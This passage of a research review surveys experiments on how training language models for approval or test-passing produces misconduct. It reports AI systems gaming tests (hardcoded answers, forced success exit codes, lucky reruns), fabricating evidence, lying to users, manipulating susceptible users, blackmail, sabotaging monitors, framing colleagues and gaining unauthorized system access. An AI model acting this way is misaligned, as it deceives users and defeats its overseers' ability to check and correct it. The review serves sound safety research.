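Two of the three headline comparisons combine results from different models or methods. The 6.3-point sales gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in misrepresentation came from Llama with text feedback, and amounts to about one more misleading pitch in 300. In the election contest, the gain came from Llama and the misconduct from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points with the same training. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback, whose disinformation rose by about three posts in a hundred.

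Misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and check. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training even though they got more likes. Qwen made misleading sales pitches more often after training but hardly sold more. Some of the smaller increases, such as Llama's 5.7%, are no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the GPT-4o check.

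El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19% and 18% respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. The evidence is therefore strongest for populist language, which is not necessarily false and which people may or may not consider misconduct, partly depending on their politics.

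The misleading pitches cannot explain most of Llama's sales gain either. If each of the extra 0.3% of pitches flagged after text feedback had won every vote instead of half, the model's vote share would have risen by less than 0.2 points, but it rose by 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed many subtler exaggerations, most of the improvement came from something else, such as a more appealing style.

### Why approval can reward a false claim

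Even so, nothing in the training discourages a false claim. The audience's vote is a proxy for whether a message is both persuasive and true, but it measures only whether the message persuades. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A simulated shopper who likes silicone will choose that pitch, but never receives the case and so cannot return it or leave a bad review.

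Suppose a seller can describe a phone case in four ways, and the reward is the percentage of simulated shoppers who choose the pitch. The developer then adds a detector and subtracts 30 points from the reward for any pitch the detector flags as false.

| Pitch | Reward without a penalty | Reward with a perfect detector | Chance of a flag from an imperfect detector | Average reward with the imperfect detector |
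|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and true | 50 | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| Specific and true | 53 | 53 | 5% | 51.5 |
| Subtly false | 56 | 26 | 10% | 53 |
| Blatantly false | 60 | 30 | 80% | 36 |

The blatant lie scores highest when there is no penalty, and the specific, true pitch scores highest when the detector is perfect. With the imperfect detector, the subtle lie scores highest, so the penalty only trains the model to lie less obviously.

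Raising the penalty does not make the specific truth the best choice. The subtle lie earns 3 more points of approval than the specific truth and is flagged 5 percentage points more often, so its average reward is higher at any penalty below 60. At 60, the subtle lie, the specific truth and the vague pitch all average 50. Above 60, the vague pitch is best, because the detector sometimes flags true details as well. A better detector can make the specific truth the best choice. If it caught 20% of subtle lies instead of 10%, the original 30-point penalty would lower their average reward to 50, below the 51.5 for the specific truth.

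### Manipulating the few users who respond to it

An earlier experiment also produced a shift from an obvious lie to a subtler tactic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking software returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tend to give a thumbs-down when told about the error, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

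Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter often did not flag this as harmful.

The other settings covered therapy-like conversations, advice on risky choices, and political questions. In the therapy setting, users described a harmful urge, such as wanting to take drugs. Williams and colleagues split these users into one group that rewarded encouragement and another that rewarded sound advice, and included hints about each user's character in the text the assistant read. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the assistant learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else properly.

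The group made up only 2% of users, but this did not protect it because the assistant could tell its members from everyone else. If the assistant had to treat all users alike, encouraging drug use would please that 2% and displease the other 98%. Hints about which group a user belongs to let it earn approval from both. An average over all users would hardly show the problem, since at most 2% of conversations would be harmful. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) showed no difference between this model and the original.

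Adding general safety examples did not help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But they improved the model's scores on those standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

Williams and colleagues tested the assistant only on simulated users, who approved of harmful responses because they were prompted to. The experiment shows what a model learns if some users respond this way, but not how many real users do.

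### Later experiments and attempted remedies

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) report the largest increase in false claims, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with another language model as the juror. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims are easier to identify than in a sales pitch. The reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's estimated probability of conviction.

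Qwen3-4B moved a juror who started at 10% up by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. It also fabricated more in two tasks it wasn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

Wei and colleagues compared several remedies. Listing forbidden tactics in the instructions and training on examples of honest persuasion both helped at first, but the effect faded once the model was trained for conviction alone. The model noted in its written reasoning which tactics the instructions prohibited, yet used them anyway. Training also made models worse at recognizing their own fabrications. Extra practice at recognizing them brought accuracy close to 100% but barely changed the amount of misconduct, because the reward still favoured it.

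Directly penalizing misconduct worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misconduct that a judge model detected. For comparison, moving a juror from 10% to 100% certainty added 0.9. The penalty cut the number of types of misconduct per trial by more than half, but persuasion improved by only 26% to 27%. When the models first learned from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, misconduct fell by 60% to 72% and persuasion improved by 31% to 49%.

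The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than false or distorted evidence, which is consistent with the phone case example if distortions are harder to detect. The same model played the juror, imposed the penalty and measured the misconduct, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to tactics it does not recognize.

Rewarding a model for outcomes does not always make it more deceptive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that such a reward did not clearly increase deception in a model that already deceived in 51% of cases, though this may be partly because the training was limited. Combining the same reward with fine-tuning towards honesty lowered the rate to 40%. Models can also learn to deceive without any change to their neural networks. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Ying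 and colleagues in which agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

Companies that offer training services can also refuse certain jobs. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. This doesn't stop people from training open-weight models themselves, and each of El and Zou's runs on such models took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor.

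### Do the results hold for people?

The main objection to these experiments is that the audience was a language model, which can differ from real users in many ways. El and Zou acknowledge that it may prefer messages written in its own style. If so, we could learn little about people from either the gain or the deception.

El and Zou have some evidence that the gain carries over to humans. They asked paid participants to compare sales pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in simulation. The reported p < 0.001 somewhat overstates the significance, because it treats the choices as independent although they came from only 38 people. El and Zou did not test whether false claims helped win these choices. At the rate measured in simulation, only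 about one of the trained model's 49 pitches would have contained a misrepresentation, so the test shows that the gain transfers but provides almost no evidence about deception.

Optimizing for approval also works in a real market. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's ad-writing model to produce text like the versions of past ads that people had clicked most. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, about 3.3% of views of its ads led to a click, compared with about 3.1% for a model that imitated selected ads, a relative increase of 6.7%. The researchers measured clicks, which are a proxy for purchases, and how many versions advertisers used, but not whether the ads remained truthful.

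*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how optimizing models for persuasion affects their truthfulness. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. The researchers trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies. With open-weight models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

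The false claims did not seem to cause the gain. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. Persuasion depended much more on how many factual claims a model made, and the models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. Optimizing for persuasion can therefore make a model less truthful even if its listeners do not reward falsehood. These findings also suggest that penalizing false claims might reduce persuasion less with people than it did with Wei and colleagues' simulated juror.

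Fine-tuning on successful conversations, a method similar to El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning, raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make the models more persuasive. The harm therefore depends on the training method as well as the goal.

The clearest case of a model trained to win approval from real users is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version of GPT-4o flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed off, but a trial with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

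OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy, but it made other changes at the same time, so the case does not isolate their effect. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Real users also sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Such conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than average. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to exploit this kind of small minority of users, but Sharma and colleagues did not find that Claude had learned to target anyone.

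Whether people penalize a false claim depends largely on whether they find out it was false. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was either always right or always wrong. Participants who learned the correct answer after each question followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Those who never learned the answers followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. A shopper finds out what a phone case is made of when it arrives, but someone who reads an invented statistic in a campaign speech may never learn it was false.

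## Cheating learned in coding environments and how far it spreads

Coding environments provide the best-studied example of an unwanted strategy that spreads beyond the environment where a model learned it. These environments usually contain no customers, rivals or audience. A model writes a program, and automatic tests decide its reward. Cheating on those tests can spread to behaviour unrelated to programming. This is a bigger leap than that of the model that learned to invent evidence as a prosecutor and then also invented more when it sold houses, because both of those tasks involve persuasion. A strategy learned from simulated customers or competitors might spread as far as cheating on tests does.

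### Passing the tests without solving the task

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The tests run the function on the lists (3, 8, 5), (2, 2) and (−4, −1), and check that it returns 8, 2 and −1. The model could cheat by writing a function that checks for these three lists and returns the expected answers, instead of comparing the numbers in each list. That function would pass every test but fail on almost any other list. This is reward hacking, because passing the tests is only a proxy for writing a program that works.

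A developer can catch this cheat by adding lists that the model has not seen, but some other cheats would pass any number of extra tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe three that worked in their training environments. The model can return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with, end the test program early with the code that means success, or add a settings file that changes how the testing software reports results. All three are possible because the model's program can affect the software that checks it.

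Reinforcement learning can quickly make a rare cheat common, especially on hard problems. Golechha and colleagues gave 4 points for passing the tests and 1 point for writing in the right format, and removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try. Suppose a small model attempts one of the remaining problems eight times. Seven honest attempts fail and score 1 point each, and one attempt cheats and scores 5. The group's average is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 1.32, so GRPO gives the cheating attempt a weight of 2.65 and each honest one a weight of −0.38. Training therefore makes cheating more likely and honest attempts less likely, even if one of the honest attempts was nearly right.

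### Anthropic's November 2025 study

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research group, studied how far such cheating spreads. They started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. In some runs, they taught it about the cheats by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described them. In others, they described the cheats in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models and that were vulnerable to these cheats.

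The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It then also misbehaved in tests unrelated to the programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports deception and sabotage, including some that interfered with human oversight. Nobody had rewarded the model for this misbehaviour. Researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other areas.

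The model showed no increase in misconduct after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that the later increase came from the cheating rather than from reading the documents.

### The same experiment with open models

Outsiders cannot repeat this study exactly, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights or its training environments. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt it with four open-weight models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They wrote about 70,000 documents describing the cheats. As a control, they trained the same models on the same programming problems with the cheats disabled.

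Six tests adapted from Anthropic's study measured misconduct. One gives the model a chance to frame a colleague, and another lets it disrupt a monitoring system. The table gives the share of responses that showed misconduct. The runs with prompts in the table are among those with the most misconduct, while the runs with documents include every one in which the model learned to cheat.

| Model | How it learned of the cheats | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
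|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them in most runs, even though it also included an instruction not to. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

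The spread was much less consistent. Among the models that had read the documents, Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its control. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B because its control had also become somewhat worse. In another set of runs, which accidentally combined documents and prompts, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat but misbehaved significantly less than before. Most of the increase in the Olmo models that had read the documents came from the test about framing a colleague, so the average makes the change look broader than it was.

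Golechha and colleagues also found that training on the documents alone raised misconduct in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, which contradicts Anthropic's result. They used only these documents at that stage, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested mixing the documents with ordinary text. For these two models, some of the misconduct may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than from practising it.

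The results also depend on how misconduct is counted. The original tests sometimes marked gibberish, confusion or academic discussion from small models as misconduct, so Golechha and colleagues replaced the graders with a stricter one. Together, the results support the claim that cheating can spread to other behaviour, but not that it usually does.

### Why cheating might spread

The leading explanation is that training changes the kind of character the model plays. A pretrained model is trained on text by and about many kinds of people and can continue any of it. Anthropic argues that human-like behaviour seems to be the default for an assistant, so developers don't have to build it in. If training rewards a model for breaking rules in one task, the easiest adjustment may be to play a character who breaks rules generally.

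OpenAI has found some direct evidence for this. Its researchers identified a pattern of activity inside a model that strengthens when narrow training leads to broader bad behaviour. The model had learned the pattern from text that describes bad behaviour. Artificially raising the pattern's activity made the model behave worse, and lowering it made the model behave better, so the pattern helps cause the misconduct.

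If this explanation is right, whether a shortcut is allowed should matter as much as the shortcut itself. Taking a shortcut is strong evidence that an employee is dishonest if the manager has forbidden it, but no evidence if the manager has approved it. To illustrate the size of the difference with invented numbers, suppose a model is a mixture of two characters, 95% honest and 5% rule-breaking. The rule-breaker takes the shortcut in 90% of attempts whatever the instructions say, while the honest character is more likely to take it if it is allowed. Bayes' rule then gives the rule-breaker's share of the mixture after the model has taken the shortcut once or twice.

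| Instructions about the shortcut | Chance that the honest character takes it | Rule-breaker's share after one shortcut | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 1% | 83% | 99.8% |
| Not mentioned | 5% | 49% | 94% |
| Permitted | 80% | 6% | 6% |

For example, the middle row's 49% is 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05). Real training adjusts a neural network's weights and does not apply Bayes' rule to two characters. But the example predicts that a strict ban will make the spread worse if the model cheats anyway, and that permission to cheat will nearly prevent the spread.

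In Anthropic's study, models that learned to cheat despite a strict prohibition were more likely to sabotage and lie, according to The Decoder's headline. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but showed little of the other misconduct. Researchers call this kind of instruction *inoculation prompting*. Anthropic also reports that a model trained on written examples of cheating on tests did not pick up the habit if the prompts in those examples had asked for cheating.

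Results from open models were less clear. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six different instructions, ranging from a request not to cheat to a request to cheat. It learned to cheat with all of them, earliest when asked to and latest when told not to. But misconduct on the tests about framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor was highest with some of the permissive instructions, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. This was one small model, and misconduct was low throughout, so the result is a reason for caution about inoculation prompting but does not refute it.

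### Closing the loophole or permitting the shortcut

The most obvious remedy is to fix the environment so that cheating no longer earns reward. If the task is to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, the developer could run the tests in a separate program that the model cannot change, and use new lists each time. If the model never succeeds at cheating, it does not learn a habit of cheating that could spread, and it has to learn to solve the problem. Anthropic's study found that preventing the cheating also prevented the other misconduct.

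Developers have difficulty finding every loophole before a model does. A developer may have thousands of environments, and a stronger model can find loopholes that nobody on the staff has thought of. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 investigation of several security incidents that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. The company is repairing or removing environments that reward misconduct.

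Changing the prompt to permit shortcuts in general limits the damage even from loopholes the developer has not found, and it takes almost no extra work. However, it does not fix the environment. The model still cheats in training, so it earns reward for programs that do not work and learns less about writing good ones.

Giving a model permission to cheat might also teach it to ignore what its users want. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the strategy is reasonable, though he admits it sounds insane. He argues that a model can learn how to do something without becoming inclined to do it, as long as training clearly separates the two. He expects the method to become less reliable for sufficiently advanced systems, but thinks the problem it solves may also change by then.

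A developer could close every loophole it knows of and also use permissive instructions in case it missed any.

### Why chat training did not repair agent tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to correct the cheating model afterwards with a common kind of safety training, in which people or other models rate an assistant's replies in ordinary conversations and the model learns to give replies with high ratings. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where it used tools and worked more independently.

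This is arguably worse than no improvement, because a developer who tests the model only in conversation will conclude that the training worked. Safety examples gave the same false confidence in the assistant that learned to manipulate a few susceptible users.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a gap can arise, using a different problem. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed or sabotaged people in fictional dilemmas when this served the goal they had been given. The researchers concluded that this happened mainly because nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations without tools, rather than because Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Those conversations had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but they did not show the model how to behave when it read a company's emails and could act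 on them.

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training provides no guidance, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the situation as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI and continuing it as science fiction often would. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

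As part of the remedy, the researchers added descriptions of tools to existing safety conversations and made the background instructions more varied. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were of no use in answering them. Training on a mixture that included these altered conversations improved behaviour in the agent dilemmas faster than training on the plain conversations did. The method resembles domain randomization, and seems to stop a model from learning to behave well only when it has no tools.

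### Training that carries over

Kutasov and colleagues then compared several kinds of training examples for the fictional dilemmas. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

The direct approach was to train on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted the temptation to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also explained why the model's choice was right, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

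The best results came from examples that looked much less like the test. In these, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant, which has no tools and nothing at stake, answers thoughtfully. About 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model also did better in a broader automated audit, whereas training on test-like dilemmas had improved little besides the test score.

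The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When preparing the examples, Claude also rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

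Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* how much such documents can influence later training. They first trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then trained both on the same examples of good behaviour. The models came to hold different values because the examples were compatible with more than one principle, and the documents determined which one each model learned.

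These successes do not solve the problem in coding environments. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it. Their later reinforcement learning used environments aimed at harmlessness, so it did not test whether good behavior persists after a model is rewarded thousands of times for cheating.

Anthropic's researchers also differ on how well alignment training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery.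 The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, so the agents could see after each attempt whether a method worked. Developers have no such benchmark for a model's character as a whole, or for a cheat that nobody has discovered.

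### Reward hacking in newer models

Newer models still cheat, sometimes in ways nobody taught them. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, describes kinds of cheating that Anthropic had not seen in earlier models. In one case, the model ran the same program repeatedly until a noisy measurement gave a good result. It wrote in its notes, "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement", and planned eight more runs "to get a lucky low". The model was deliberately exploiting the optimizer's curse. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of nine runs looks about 1.5 standard deviations better than the program really is.

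In that case, the model's notes revealed the cheat, but developers cannot count on this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. On a small scale, Golechha and colleagues found that some of their models wrote as if they were trying to solve the programming problem properly, then submitted a cheat. This happened more often when training penalized the model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour, although the researchers compared only a few runs.

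Models have also done harm outside their test environments. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, the models' biased reasoning in their own favour, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed anything so serious. Anthropic has since added a security exercise that cannot be solved within the rules, to see whether a model gives up or breaks them.

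Anthropic has not traced the incidents to cheating in coding environments, although one would expect a model rewarded for passing tests by any available means to be willing to do harm for a narrow task. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, and thinks it has become less common in newer models because training environments have improved.

### Warnings and doubts

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They argued that this training rewards a model for a high score and not for helping people. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent in a UK AI Security Institute test that invented a second user to persuade a human that its harmful request was reasonable. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover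 within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), by takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them.

According to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that improving environments by fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, similarly argues that developers have only crude tools for controlling how a model generalizes, so they may not have many ways to fix it if it generalizes badly.

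Sceptics can point out that these experiments made misconduct unusually likely. The researchers told the models about the cheats, left the loopholes open and then trained on hard problems where cheating was often the only way to earn reward. In some open models, reading the documents alone increased misconduct. The tests also offer tempting opportunities that ordinary users rarely provide. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the company's earlier blackmail exercise was meant to produce "results that are visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. That exercise did not involve reward hacking, but it too shows that a striking example can be poor evidence of how often something happens.

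The objection applies most strongly to the rates. One model framed a colleague in 65% of one test's runs, after training only on documents about cheating and then on programming tasks full of loopholes. A company cannot infer from that figure how often its own assistant would do the same. The objection is weaker against the claim that cheating can spread. Golechha and colleagues note that descriptions of cheats could easily get into ordinary training data and may already have done so, and Mythos Preview found new cheats without such help. It is unclear whether cheats that a model discovers itself spread as readily as cheats it has read about. They may spread less, because no document has labelled them as cheating, or more, because the model had to work out how to get around the rules.
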